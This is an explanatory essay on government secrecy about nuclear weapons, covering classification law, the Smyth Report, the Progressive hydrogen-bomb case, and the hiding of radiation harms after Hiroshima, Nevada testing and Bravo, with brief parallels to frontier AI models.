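# State secrecy about catastrophic technologies, from nuclear weapons to frontier AI

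## State secrets and the special law made for the atom

State secrecy means that a government deliberately keeps information from other governments, its own citizens or parts of itself. Some of it is widely accepted, such as hiding the names of undercover agents. Secrecy about technologies that can kill very large numbers of people is a harder case, because it often keeps information from the people the technology may hurt. The longest record of such secrecy concerns nuclear weapons. Governments that built and tested them often hid the weapons' effects from their own citizens, and the United States wrote a separate secrecy law for them that is still in force. The most capable AI systems now raise a similar problem.

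### What makes something a state secret

The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele defined a secret as information that one party intentionally conceals from another. In *Deep Secrecy*, the legal scholar David Pozen (2010) adapted her account to governments, where many people keep a secret and many have a claim to know it. On this approach, a state secret is information that officials deliberately conceal.

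The intention matters. Government offices are full of unpublished paper, most of it dull. A radiation survey that sits in a filing cabinet because the agency had no money for printing is a failure to publish. The same survey becomes a secret when an official decides that the people living nearby shouldn't read it. (From outside it can be hard to tell which has happened, and an official who wants to keep something quiet can simply let it sit.)

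Privacy is also different from state secrecy. A person doesn't have to tell the public about a private illness, and a government that refuses to release someone's medical file is protecting that person. But officials in their public role act in the citizens' name and spend their taxes, so, as Pozen argues, every citizen of a democracy may claim access to what the government knows, even on matters that affect that citizen only remotely. Citizens have this claim by default, though a stronger one may override it.

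Officials can keep a secret without lying, by staying silent or declining to answer. In practice, though, secrecy tends to lead to lies. The CIA's doctrine of "plausible deniability", for instance, called for covert operations to be planned so that the United States could plausibly deny involvement if they were discovered.

### Shallow and deep secrets

Pozen's main distinction is between shallow and deep secrets, which differ in how much outsiders know about their own ignorance. A secret is shallow if ordinary citizens understand that the government is denying them relevant information and have some ability to estimate what it is. His example is the US intelligence budget as it stood when he wrote. Everyone knew it existed, many people knew roughly what it contained, and members of Congress could look at it. A secret is deep if a small group of similarly placed officials conceals its existence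 from the public and other officials, so that nobody outside the group can learn about it, check it or influence what the group does.

The Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the first atomic bombs, is the natural example of a deep secret, though an imperfect one. According to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a chapter in a history of the US system, relatively few people even at the highest levels of government knew the project's purpose before the bombing of Hiroshima. But physicists had noticed their colleagues disappearing to a remote part of New Mexico. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory there, told the Senate in 1945 that he thought every physicist in the country had known what the laboratory was doing. Even the *Minerals Yearbook* for 1943, an annual reference work, reported that a government programme with priority over all other mineral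 purchases had greatly stimulated uranium production, and added that "most of the facts were buried in War Department secrecy."

A secret's depth is a matter of degree. Pozen measures it by how many people know the secret exists, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and when they find out. Depth also depends on how one describes the secret. Americans in 1943 expected their government to be developing weapons, but hardly any expected an atomic bomb.

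Citizens can challenge a shallow secret by demanding the document, suing for it, or voting against the people withholding it. They can't do this with a deep secret, because they don't know it exists. Pozen would treat a secret assassination plot as deep even if the public heard of it immediately after it was carried out, because by then nobody could have stopped it.

### Classification: an official has to decide

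Most American state secrets come from classification, an official decision to restrict information to cleared people because its release would harm national security. The system rests mainly on presidential orders. Franklin Roosevelt issued the first in March 1940, relying on a 1938 statute about military installations. The Congressional Research Service's *Security Classification Policy and Procedure* found no sign in the statute's history that Congress had expected it to lead to such a system. A 1951 order gave non-military agencies the power to classify as well.

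The current rules are in Executive Order 13526, the White House's *Classified National Security Information*, which President Obama signed in December 2009. It sets four conditions:

- The person classifying must have the authority to do so. The President, the Vice President and agency heads have it, along with officials to whom they delegate it in writing.
- The government must own, produce or control the information.
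- The information must fall into one of eight categories, which include military plans, intelligence methods, weapons of mass destruction, and the "vulnerabilities or capabilities" of systems that bear on national security.
- The official must judge that unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe the damage.

Information is classified Confidential if its disclosure is expected to cause damage, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. Anyone who later copies or summarizes the material applies the same marking, and doesn't need the authority to classify to do so.

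Under the order, officials who have significant doubt about the need to classify information are supposed to leave it unclassified, although the order gives nobody a right to enforce this in court. Officials also may not classify information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, or to spare a person or agency embarrassment. These rules don't guarantee compliance, and critics have long complained of overclassification, which means keeping information secret when its release would do no real harm to security.

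A more basic gap in the test is that none of its four conditions covers what citizens lose by not knowing. The order defines damage as harm to the national defense or foreign relations from disclosure, so harm from concealment does not count. The public interest comes in only when officials decide whether to release information, and they may weigh it then "in some exceptional cases" and at their own discretion.

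To see classified material, a person needs a favourable decision on eligibility (a security clearance), a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need-to-know". A person has a need-to-know only if someone in the executive branch has determined that they require the information to carry out or assist a lawful government function. A family that lives downwind of a test site and wants the wind forecast has no need-to-know in this sense. In an emergency, an agency head may disclose classified information to people without clearance when that is necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life. The order gives those people no way to invoke this exception, and they would first have to know about the threat.

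Classification is supposed to be temporary. When officials classify information, they set a date or event for its declassification, normally no more than 10 years away and at most 25. Records of permanent historical value are automatically declassified after 25 years unless an agency head exempts specific information under one of nine categories, including information that would help someone make or use weapons of mass destruction. Exempted records can stay classified for 50 years, and some for 75 or longer.

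People can also ask an agency to review a particular document early, and appeal to an interagency panel if the agency refuses or fails to answer. That route is slow. In August 2026 the Information Security Oversight Office, the part of the National Archives that supervises classification, issued new procedures for the panel. Its *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions* (2026) reported a backlog of over 1,200 appeals, more than half of them filed because an agency had missed its deadline.

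### Restricted Data: secret from the moment it exists

Nuclear weapons information works the other way round. It starts out secret, and officials have to decide to let it go.

Scientists began keeping nuclear research secret before the government took an interest. In 1939 and 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard pressed his colleagues to hold back papers on nuclear fission because he feared Germany would use them. One of the withheld papers showed that graphite would work very well as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, but they never obtained enough of it. No one can know what they would have done with the right number, but the episode is about as strong a case for secrecy as this history offers. The National Defense Research Committee, a civilian-led body that the government set up in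 1940, then imposed strict "compartmentalization", under which each worker learned only what the job required. The Manhattan Project adopted and enforced this rule.

After the war, Congress had to decide how much of the wartime secrecy to keep. The first draft of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 would have left basic science free and restricted only technical information. Legislators struggled to separate the two, and news of Soviet espionage early that year made them more cautious. The final Act put nearly everything into a new legal category called Restricted Data, which covered all data on the manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of fissionable material, and the use of that material to produce power.

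People in the field call such information "born classified" or "born secret". If it fits the definition, the law restricts it from the moment someone thinks of it or writes it down, without an official decision or a finding of likely damage. Someone still has to judge whether a given item fits the definition, so officials keep some discretion. The category also covers information the government never owned. In principle, a private researcher without a clearance could produce Restricted Data and have no right to possess it.

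The government has used this power a handful of times. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that then ran the nuclear programme, asked *Scientific American* to cut passages from an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe, and the magazine destroyed 3,000 printed copies. In 1979 the government won a preliminary injunction against another magazine, *The Progressive*, over a hydrogen bomb article, then dropped the case when much the same information came out elsewhere. Since 1998 only the Secretary of Energy or the deputy secretary can rule that privately produced information is Restricted Data, and they must do so personally and in writing. This brings the "born secret" rule for private work somewhat closer to ordinary classification.

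A second Atomic Energy Act replaced the first in 1954, mainly because American industry wanted to build power stations and President Eisenhower wanted to share civilian nuclear technology with friendly countries. It kept the category of Restricted Data and explicitly added weapon design to it, but made data easier to release. Under the 1946 Act, the five-member Commission could release data only if publication would not "adversely affect" the common defense and security. Quist explains in *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information* that this standard was severe because almost any technical fact might help an adversary a little. The 1954 Act requires only that publication carry no "undue risk". Unlike the 1946 Act, it also lists "public understanding" among the reasons for spreading scientific and technical information about atomic energy.

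Today the Department of Energy has authority over Restricted Data across the whole government, according to its *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018). Access requires a clearance and a need to know. For data mainly about the military use of weapons, the U.S. Code's *Control of Information* requires the Department of Defense to agree to publication, and the President settles any dispute. Such data can also move into a category called Formerly Restricted Data, which is still secret despite its name. The statute calls for continuous review of what could safely be released, but the 25-year rule for other classified records does not apply. Since 2013 officials have also been able to move weapon design information from Formerly Restricted Data back into the stricter Restricted Data category.

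The definition doesn't distinguish instructions for building a bomb from facts about what a bomb does to people nearby. "Utilization" is a broad word, and by August 1948 the Commission's Weapons Effect Classification Board was meeting at Los Alamos to advise on what to restrict. In November 1945 General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, had asked a committee of seven scientists to draft criteria for releasing information. Quist reproduces the committee's eight grounds in favour of release. Six concern the advancement of science or technology, two concern information that outsiders already had or could easily work out, and none concerns warning people of a danger.

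### Asking for the records

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which Congress passed in 1966, gives any person the right to request records from a federal agency, which must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. Exemption 1 covers properly classified information, and Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects, including Restricted Data. Other exemptions protect trade secrets, internal deliberations, personal privacy and law enforcement records. A requester can appeal a refusal and then sue. A judge may read the disputed documents in private, but judges usually defer to agencies on national security. The Act works far better on shallow secrets than on deep ones because, as Unredacted's *What is deep secrecy* (2010) points out, it is difficult to request something you don't know exists. If a record's existence is itself classified, Executive Order 13526 lets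 the agency refuse to confirm or deny that the record exists. An agency may also classify a document for the first time after someone has requested it, if a senior official takes part in the decision and considers that document individually.

### Dose, fallout and frontier models

Fallout is radioactive material that returns to the ground after a nuclear explosion, some of it nearby within hours and some of it across the world over months or years. Radiation dose measures the energy that radiation deposits in the body, usually weighted for the harm that type of radiation does. The modern unit for the weighted dose is the sievert; older American documents use the rem, which is a hundredth of a sievert. Natural sources give most people two or three thousandths of a sievert a year. A single dose of about four sieverts kills roughly half the people who receive it if they aren't treated. Much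 of the argument over nuclear testing concerns doses in between that cause no immediate illness but raise the chance of cancer years later. People can't feel such a dose, so they learn of it only if whoever measured it tells them.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported that a presidential order now encourages developers to give the US government 30 days' access to such models before release. With these models too, the people who might be harmed usually can't measure the danger for themselves.

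The question in both cases is when, if ever, a state is entitled to expose its citizens to a grave risk, or allow others to do so, without telling them what it knows. Its officials may have good reasons for silence, bad ones, or both, and the citizens cannot easily tell which.

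## Knowledge that is dangerous and knowledge of a danger

Whether a state may keep information secret depends partly on the kind of information. How-to information helps people, including the state's enemies, build, steal or use a dangerous technology. It includes the dimensions of a bomb's core and the guard rota at a plutonium store. Risk information describes what a technology can do to people and how likely that is. It includes the dose a town received from a nuclear test and the chance that a bomb would explode if the aircraft carrying it crashed. Risk information is usually most useful to the people in danger, who can take shelter, see a doctor or vote against the programme.

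Officials also keep secrets about what a technology can do. In the 1960 American presidential election, John F. Kennedy campaigned on a "missile gap" that supposedly left the United States behind the Soviet Union. According to *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*, a chapter on the harms of secrecy, intelligence from unacknowledged flights over Soviet territory suggested otherwise. His opponent, the governing party's candidate, couldn't reveal it, and Kennedy won very narrowly. Nobody can show that the secret decided the result, but voters chose a president while their government knew that a major campaign claim was probably false.

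Finally, secrecy can cover the rules officials use to decide what to release. The scientists whom Groves asked for release criteria in November 1945 also wrote a guide listing what to release and what to hold back. Quist records that they advised giving each reviewer only the part needed for the job, because the whole guide gave an overall picture of the project. Keeping such rules secret also prevents citizens from telling whether officials have broken them.

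### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom worked out a vocabulary for knowledge that does harm. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm." He listed more than thirty kinds. Five of them matter most here:

- A data hazard comes from specific data, such as a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon.
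- An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. Merely learning that a nuclear bomb is possible makes it likelier that someone will succeed in building one.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing at particularly potent ideas or data, even ones that are already public.
- An enemy hazard exists when an enemy, or a potential one, would become stronger and more threatening by obtaining the information.
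- An embarrassment hazard is the risk of distress or lost reputation when embarrassing facts about someone come out.

Information about how to make or use a dangerous technology is a data or idea hazard, and also an enemy hazard if someone hostile wants it. Information about the technology's risks can be hazardous too, but often its release mainly harms the agency that created the risk, by embarrassing it.

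Calling a piece of information hazardous settles very little. Bostrom catalogued the harms information can cause, but acknowledged that he had not weighed them against the benefits of knowing. He thought the best response to a hazard is often to do nothing, because the dangers of ignorance are frequently worse. He also warned that policies restricting information have often served special interests.

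### The Smyth Report

The American government had to decide what to publish about the atomic bomb as soon as it had used the weapon. Henry DeWolf Smyth, who chaired the physics department at Princeton, had been preparing an account of the Manhattan Project since 1944. The War Department released his account on the night of 11 August 1945, two days after the bombing of Nagasaki.

People on both sides of the disagreement about secrecy wanted *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (the Smyth Report). Smyth wrote in his preface that citizens bear the final responsibility for national policy and can discharge it wisely "only if they are informed." But General Groves used his foreword to tell readers that the book contained everything they could have, and threatened to use the Espionage Act against anyone who disclosed more. Wellerstein (2017) explains in *The Smyth Report* that about 500,000 people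 had worked on the bomb, and Groves feared a stream of small leaks unless they knew what they were allowed to disclose.

Smyth at first meant to write without any regard for secrecy and cut the secret parts afterwards, according to *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (2012). In the spring of 1945 he and Richard Tolman, a scientific adviser to Groves, drew up rules for what could stay. Quist prints them in full. They come to three conditions:

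- The information was important to a reasonable understanding of the project, or was of real scientific interest and likely to help American scientists.
- Competent scientists already knew it, or could deduce or guess it once they knew that the project had succeeded.
- It had no real bearing on making bombs, or 15 competent scientists, at most five of them senior, could discover it in a well-equipped college laboratory within a year.

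Quist reads the rules as requiring all three conditions. The original wording has an "or" between the second and third, which would make the test looser, and Wellerstein seems to read it that way. On either reading, officials judged a fact by how much it would help someone make a bomb, and none of the conditions mentioned danger to the public.

Most of the nuclear physics passed review. Groves kept out the work on the weapon itself, along with the metallurgy of plutonium and much of the chemistry. Oppenheimer disliked the draft chapters on Los Alamos because the cuts had removed so much of his laboratory's actual work. In 1962, Smyth cited the diffusion barriers that separated uranium isotopes at Oak Ridge as an example of what he had left out (*Publication of the "Smyth Report"*). He argued that such details were of enormous value to a bomb-builder but of little importance to anyone trying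 to understand the project as a whole.

Several people thought he had published too much. James Chadwick, who led the British scientists on the project, couldn't see why the Americans wanted to publish at all. He was alarmed when he read the text, but then accepted Groves's view that releasing some information would protect the rest. Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, called the report "a serious breach of security" in 1947. Eisenhower complained in 1952 that it gave the exact locations of the production plants.

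The critics' best point was that the general picture may help a rival more than the details do. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a pioneer of the French nuclear programme, considered the report invaluable to any country starting out, because it showed which lines of research could succeed. The Soviet government had a Russian translation in type by mid-November 1945 and printed about 30,000 copies, which its scientists consulted when they got stuck. (Goldschmidt still thought it right to publish, since total silence would have led to worse leaks.)

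Smyth replied that the great disclosure was the bombing of Hiroshima, which showed the world that a bomb could be made. That knowledge is an idea hazard in Bostrom's sense, and no censor could have suppressed it. Smyth also pointed out that the Soviet Union built a hydrogen bomb very quickly without any official American account to follow. He was defending his own work, and he conceded that nobody could estimate how much published information had helped other countries. His work probably saved the Soviet programme some time. But it also let Americans argue in public about who should control atomic energy, and Smyth doubted that they could have done so knowing less.

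One of the cuts backfired. The August printing contained a sentence saying that an unforeseen "poisoning" effect, in which fission products interfere with the chain reaction, had very nearly stopped the Hanford reactors from working. Someone removed it from the edition that Princeton University Press published in September. The Soviet translators worked mainly from the Princeton edition, but their version includes the missing sentence word for word, so they had evidently compared the two. Bostrom describes the general pattern, in which an adversary who notices an attempt to hide something may infer that it is valuable.

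### The hydrogen bomb article

*United States v. Progressive* raised a harder problem, because the how-to information came from a private citizen. In 1978 *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly with a circulation of about 40,000, commissioned the freelance journalist Howard Morland to write about secrecy in nuclear weapons production. Its editors hoped that demystifying the weapons would make the public more critical of them. That October Morland had a congressman send the Department of Energy questions about plutonium production, and the department responded by classifying the questions.

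Morland had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry and had never held a security clearance. Over six months he read public sources, toured weapons plants with the department's permission, interviewed employees, and worked out the basic design of a hydrogen bomb. Employees may have accidentally revealed some classified ideas in those interviews. The editors sent the department a final draft but refused its request not to publish, and the government took them to court in March 1979.

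The government's lawyers argued that the article contained Restricted Data, which is secret from the moment it exists, so it made no difference that Morland had worked it out himself. They pointed out that the Atomic Energy Act expressly allows injunctions. They also said the case differed from that of the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War whose publication the Supreme Court had refused to stop in 1971. Those documents were historical, whereas the hydrogen bomb was a weapon in current use, and the United States had promised in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty not to help other countries get such weapons.

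The magazine's lawyers replied that the information was already public. A physicist at one of the department's own laboratories swore that any competent colleague could derive it from an encyclopedia article by Edward Teller, one of the bomb's inventors. The lawyers also argued that the Act did not authorize a court to stop publication in advance, and that it was unconstitutional if it did.

Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction in late March. The government had argued that publication would substantially increase the risk of more countries getting hydrogen bombs, or getting them sooner, though it had not claimed that disaster would be immediate or inevitable. Warren accepted this as sufficient, writing that a mistaken ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all."

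The government's case weakened over the next six months. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found two detailed weapons reports on the shelves of the library at Los Alamos. The government said it had declassified them by accident, and Warren ruled that the mistake did not make them public. Scientists at Argonne National Laboratory complained to a senator that the government's sworn statements had confirmed that Morland's design was substantially correct, which nobody could have learned from unclassified sources. The department classified their letter, but a student newspaper printed it anyway. Finally, Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected facts about nuclear weapons as a hobby, wrote a letter explaining what he had deduced from public material. A Wisconsin newspaper published it on 16 September. The government dropped the case, *The Progressive* ran the article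 in November, and no appeals court ever ruled on the constitutional question.

The government had a reasonable argument for keeping this particular information secret, since a person can oppose hydrogen bombs without knowing how to build one. Even Daniel Ellsberg, who had leaked the Pentagon Papers, told Morland that he thought weapon designs should stay secret. But by 1979 a determined amateur could find the main principles, and by suing, the government revealed that Morland had found the right ones.

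### Facts that belong to both kinds

The distinction between dangerous knowledge and knowledge of a danger leaves many disputes unsettled because some facts are both. For example, a reviewer proposing cuts to one early American document wanted to shorten its discussion of plutonium's toxicity. He thought the material was of no particular use to the general public but of considerable use to an enemy trying to learn how to handle the metal safely. A worker at a plutonium plant would also have wanted to read it.

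Information about fallout can also both warn people of a danger and reveal dangerous knowledge. The proportions of different radioactive isotopes in the debris depend partly on what the bomb was made of and how it worked, so a chemist with a good sample can infer some of the design. Knowing that a weapons store has weak security alerts the neighbours to a danger but could also help a thief. A test showing that an AI model can break into a certain kind of computer network warns the network's owners and informs attackers.

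The "mosaic" argument extends this to facts that are harmless alone. Such a fact may complete a secret when combined with other harmless facts, so officials may want to withhold all of them. Morland and Hansen showed that outsiders can piece together secrets this way. Physicists at the University of Pennsylvania had come close decades earlier. They had worked on radar and sonar during the war but not on the bomb, and they held seminars to work out the physics behind the Smyth Report. The child of one of them recalled in Princeton Alumni Weekly that security concerns delayed their book from 1946 to 1948, and that they agreed to drop a discussion of implosion, the use of explosives to squeeze a bomb's core.

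The mosaic argument has no obvious limit. Almost any fact could be the one that completes a secret, and an official can't explain why without describing the other facts. The argument is also much stronger for some facts, such as the clues to a bomb design that Morland was collecting, than for others. The radiation dose in a particular town is a poor clue to a design, because many different bombs could have produced it.

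One reply to this objection is that officials can usually warn people of a danger without revealing how to produce it. They can publish a summary, give a range instead of an exact figure, or wait. People living downwind need to know roughly what radiation dose to expect and when, but they don't need the isotope ratios. In 1948 the Atomic Energy Commission separated information about the military use of atomic weapons from information about their design and production, so that people with only military clearances could see the former. It did this for its own purposes, not for the public, but this suggests that officials could sort the material when they had a reason to.

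After the Cold War, a National Research Council committee recommended that the Department of Energy make such separation routine. The National Academies' *Summary of Recommendations* called for "high fences around narrow areas", meaning strict protection for a few narrowly defined subjects and little or none elsewhere. Officials would keep the classified parts of a document apart from the rest. Where they couldn't, they would write an unclassified version of any significant document that interested the public. Each secret document would carry a review date. The committee wanted the department to count informed public debate as a benefit of release, though not always a decisive one.

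These methods work better for doses than for idea hazards. A summary can't make an idea hazard safer, because the brief statement that a bomb is possible is the dangerous part. Summaries can also mislead. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup* argues that the Smyth Report left readers believing that physicists had built the bomb almost alone, when much of the difficulty lay in the chemistry and engineering that Smyth omitted. Wellerstein attributes the slant to the security rules and to the physicists' natural interest in their own field. Neither explanation requires deliberate deception, so even an honest summary may give people the wrong idea.

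Delaying disclosure makes sense for how-to information that will go out of date, or for a security flaw that someone can fix next month. A delayed fallout warning is useless because people need it within hours, and the truth about the missile gap was of little use to voters after the 1960 election.

Officials can often publish the principles of secrecy rules and withhold the examples that would reveal too much. The 1945 scientists' committee was handled in roughly this way. Its detailed guide stayed secret, but the government published the committee's general views in a press release in February 1946. The National Research Council's committee wanted to go further by debating new rules openly and giving the public real opportunities to contribute before officials adopted them.

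## How governments hid what nuclear weapons did to people

Officials could have told the public what the atomic bomb did to human bodies without explaining how to build one. They had their first chance to do so within days of Hiroshima and handled it badly.

A nuclear explosion harms people through blast, heat and radiation. Some of the radiation arrives in the first minute, and its deadliest forms, neutrons and gamma rays, pass deep into the body. The rest comes from material that stays radioactive afterwards, including fallout. General Groves's statements about Hiroshima were roughly right about the lingering radiation but badly wrong about the initial burst.

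### Groves and the reports from Japan

On 17 August 1945, eleven days after the bombing, patients at a Hiroshima hospital began to lose their hair and bleed under the skin. Some who had arrived with minor injuries and seemed to be recovering then died. Their doctor, Michihiko Hachiya, found that the patients had very few white blood cells, and on 26 August he posted a notice about radiation sickness. Malloy's *A Very Pleasant Way to Die* calls this one of the first attempts to study the illness scientifically.

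Groves learned of these deaths from Japanese radio broadcasts. On 25 August he telephoned Charles Rea, a surgeon who ran the base hospital at the Oak Ridge uranium plant and had no expertise in radiation. According to the transcript, *Memorandum of Telephone conversations between General Groves and Lt. Col. Rea* (1945), Rea blamed the deaths on "good thermal burns" and both men called the reports propaganda. Groves said that the Japanese were trying to "create sympathy". He thought the most damaging report was an American news story that said radiation laboratories in the United States already knew this illness well. In a second call that morning, Rea admitted that "we do know what some of these effects are" and that they depended on the dose, but he still thought burns were the main cause.

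Kaplan (2023) argues in *A New Chilling Secret About the Manhattan Project* that Groves misled people first out of ignorance, then out of denial, and finally through "willful deception". An official in denial could learn the facts but finds reasons not to believe them, so to show deception a historian needs evidence that the official knew better. That evidence usually comes from private papers that contradict the public statements.

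Ignorance about radiation was real at the start. Before August 1945, most of the project's scientists assumed that the blast or heat would kill anyone close enough to receive a lethal dose. The National Security Archive's *Armed Forces and Military Strategy* describes officials as "startlingly unprepared" for the evidence of long-term effects. Malloy found that President Truman and his secretaries of state and war knew almost nothing about the bomb's radiation when they decided to use the bomb, partly because Groves had compartmentalized information so tightly. The project's doctors knew much more, from studies on animals and people. Oppenheimer had also warned Groves's deputy, Thomas Farrell, about direct radiation and fallout, in a memo reprinted in Milestone Documents' *Memorandum on the Radiological Dangers of a Nuclear Detonation*. After the first test in New Mexico, the chief medical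 officer, Stafford Warren, told Groves that the falling dust had been potentially "a very serious hazard" across a band nearly 90 miles long.

On 31 August Groves told reporters that radiation had killed nobody. The next day four project scientists completed a study concluding that it had killed some people. George Kistiakowsky, who coordinated the study, wrote to Oppenheimer that Groves had "stuck his neck out by a mile". He hesitated to pass the study on because it contradicted Groves's public denial.

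The case that Groves was deceptive rests mainly on his testimony to the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945) on 28 November. When a senator asked whether any radioactivity remained in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Groves answered "a very positive 'none.'" He said that radiation had caused relatively few casualties, and that it would take an accident for the average person within range to die of it. He added that people who received a smaller but still fatal dose would die without undue suffering, and that doctors had told him "it is a very pleasant way to die." He also said that an overexposed worker just needed time away from the material.

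The day before Groves testified, Warren wrote to him that of about 4,000 patients admitted to hospitals in the two cities, 1,300 showed effects of radiation, and about half of those had died. Kaplan puts three days between the memo and the testimony, but the hearing record implies one, so Groves may not have read the memo by then. However, Malloy points out that the survey teams Groves sent to Japan had already confirmed the delayed deaths, and concludes that Groves could no longer plausibly deny them.

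Some of what Groves told the senators was true. The bombs had exploded high in the air, the survey teams found only slight contamination on the ground, and stories that nobody could live in the cities for seventy years were wrong. When a senator asked about a bomb exploded in the ground, Groves acknowledged that an explosion at or near ground level would have caused a considerable number of radiation casualties and left an area that people would have to avoid. His description of radiation's toll as "relatively small" is harder to defend. Warren's figures overstate radiation's share of all the deaths, because hospital patients had already survived the first hours. But *The Effects of Atomic Bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki*, a government survey published in 1946, reported Warren's estimate that radiation caused 7 or 8 percent of deaths and said that most medical investigators put the share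 at 15 to 20 percent or more. Even 7 percent of the lowest death tolls that Groves gave the committee is more than 7,000 people.

Malloy thinks Groves feared that people would class the bomb with chemical and biological weapons, which would make it harder to test or use again. Senator Brien McMahon, the committee's chairman, noticed how often the War Department had denied any harm from radioactivity and asked whether the department felt there was something morally wrong. Groves said no, and added that if he had to choose between sparing thousands of Japanese from radiation and saving ten times as many American lives, he would save the Americans.

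The basic facts came out quickly in the United States. Philip Morrison, a project physicist who had surveyed the damage in Japan, contradicted Groves before the same committee on 6 December. The Manhattan Engineer District's official account, *The Atomic Bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki*, compiled under Groves, included a section on radiation injuries. Historians did not see the private papers that show what Groves had known until much later.

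### Two sets of censors in Japan

The Japanese government was the first to hide the damage. *Roots of Nuclearism* (Hook, 1988) compares what officials knew with what appeared in the *Asahi Shimbun*, a leading newspaper. On 7 August the newspaper reported that incendiary bombs had "slightly damaged" Hiroshima. The next evening the physicist Nishina Yoshio told the prime minister's office that an atomic bomb had completely wiped out the city. For days afterwards the authorities still spoke of a "new-type bomb", told people to wear white underwear and gloves, and said that damage at Nagasaki would probably be relatively light. A staff officer overstated the protection clothing gave by assuring readers that they would be "absolutely safe" from the heat if they covered themselves, although covering the skin does help against burns and the American government gave similar advice ten years later.

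Censorship lapsed when Japan surrendered, and for about a month the *Asahi* could describe the bombings from the victims' point of view. On 15 September 1945 it printed an article in which Hatoyama Ichiro, a future prime minister, called the use of the bomb a war crime worse than poison gas. The American occupation authorities suspended the paper for 48 hours. Their Press Code took effect on 19 September, and censorship under it lasted until the end of October 1949.

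*The little known history of secrecy and censorship*, by the historian Janet Farrell Brodie in The Conversation, describes how American officials confiscated Japanese doctors' case notes, biopsy slides, photographs and films and shipped them to the United States. Much of this material stayed classified for years, and some for decades. Four American teams wrote reports on the medical effects, and the government classified them all secret or top secret. These records would have been useful to doctors still treating survivors.

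The censorship was never complete. Literary Hub's *After Hiroshima and Nagasaki* notes that rough casualty figures were public while details emerged slowly, and that reporter Leslie Nakashima filed a dispatch from Hiroshima on 27 August. John Hersey's account of six survivors became an American bestseller in 1946, but a Japanese translation didn't appear until 1949.

### Fallout over Nevada and Utah

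In 1950 the US government published *The Effects of Atomic Weapons*, a technical handbook prepared at Los Alamos that explained radiation injury, contamination and ways of protecting oneself. Any American could buy it, which is strong evidence that officials did not hide the whole subject. But the handbook was general, and a family in Utah couldn't use it to find out how much fallout had recently landed on their pasture.

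In January 1951, the Atomic Energy Commission began exploding nuclear bombs in Nevada. According to a 1994 account in the Deseret News by a fierce critic of the programme, Los Alamos scientists had briefly studied the dangers the previous summer. Enrico Fermi, who had built the first nuclear reactor, wanted the study's conclusions to stress "the extreme uncertainty" of the evidence, and urged that people downwind stay inside and then wash. The Commission promised "adequate assurance of safety" when it announced the tests.

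The US Atomic Energy Commission gave manufacturers of photographic film information about fallout that it did not give to families who drank milk. Radioactive particles fog film, and fallout from the 1945 Trinity test had spoiled some of Eastman Kodak's stock by contaminating its packaging. When radioactive snow fell near the company's plant in Rochester, New York, in early 1951, Kodak complained, and the Commission agreed to tell the industry in advance about tests and where the fallout was likely to go.

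Cows eat the iodine-131 that falls on grass and pass it into their milk, and the thyroid gland of a child who drinks the milk concentrates it. Half of the iodine decays every eight days, so farmers could have fed their cows stored hay, or parents could have used powdered milk for a few weeks. Officials may have simply responded to the group that had Geiger counters and lawyers, without comparing it with anyone else. This difference in treatment received wide attention only in 1997, when Senator Tom Harkin raised it at a hearing.

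The worst of the Nevada fallout came in the spring of 1953. According to the Deseret News, Shields Warren (not Stafford Warren), the head of the Commission's Division of Biology and Medicine, had warned in 1952 against above-ground explosions in the continental United States larger than a recent 12-kiloton test. In 1953 the Commission fired several larger bombs, including one of 43 kilotons in April and one of 32 kilotons on 19 May. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), a history written for the government's nuclear regulator, reports that after the May test the Commission advised residents of St. George, Utah, to stay indoors until the cloud had passed, and stopped traffic on main roads to check it for contamination. But Commission officials insisted that the radiation was too weak to hurt anyone.

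Sheep farmers in southern Utah then reported extraordinary losses, which the Deseret News puts at more than 5,000 animals. In January 1954, after an investigation, the Commission announced that the deaths could not be attributed to radiation. Mazuzan and Walker note that it left out the doubts of some scientists who had worked on the investigation. The Commission may have believed its conclusion, and scientists and lawyers argued about the sheep for decades. But by omitting the doubts, it presented a disputed judgement as settled. The public could not begin to check the Commission's account until 1979, when Congress got the files declassified.

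### Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb called Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its designers expected a yield of about 5 or 6 megatons (millions of tons of TNT), but it produced 15 because they had wrongly treated one form of lithium in the fuel as nearly inert. The bomb stood at ground level, so the fireball sucked up huge quantities of coral, and high-altitude winds carried the debris east towards inhabited islands.

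White ash fell for hours on Rongelap, where 64 people lived. They had no warning and didn't know what it was, and some of the children played in it. The US Navy evacuated them about two days later, and by then many had been vomiting. On 11 March the Commission announced that it had moved 28 Americans and 236 islanders as a precaution during a "routine" test. It acknowledged some unexpected exposure but said there were no burns and everyone was well. The claim about burns may have been literally true that day, since radiation burns take a week or two to appear, but soon afterwards the islanders developed burns and began losing their hair.

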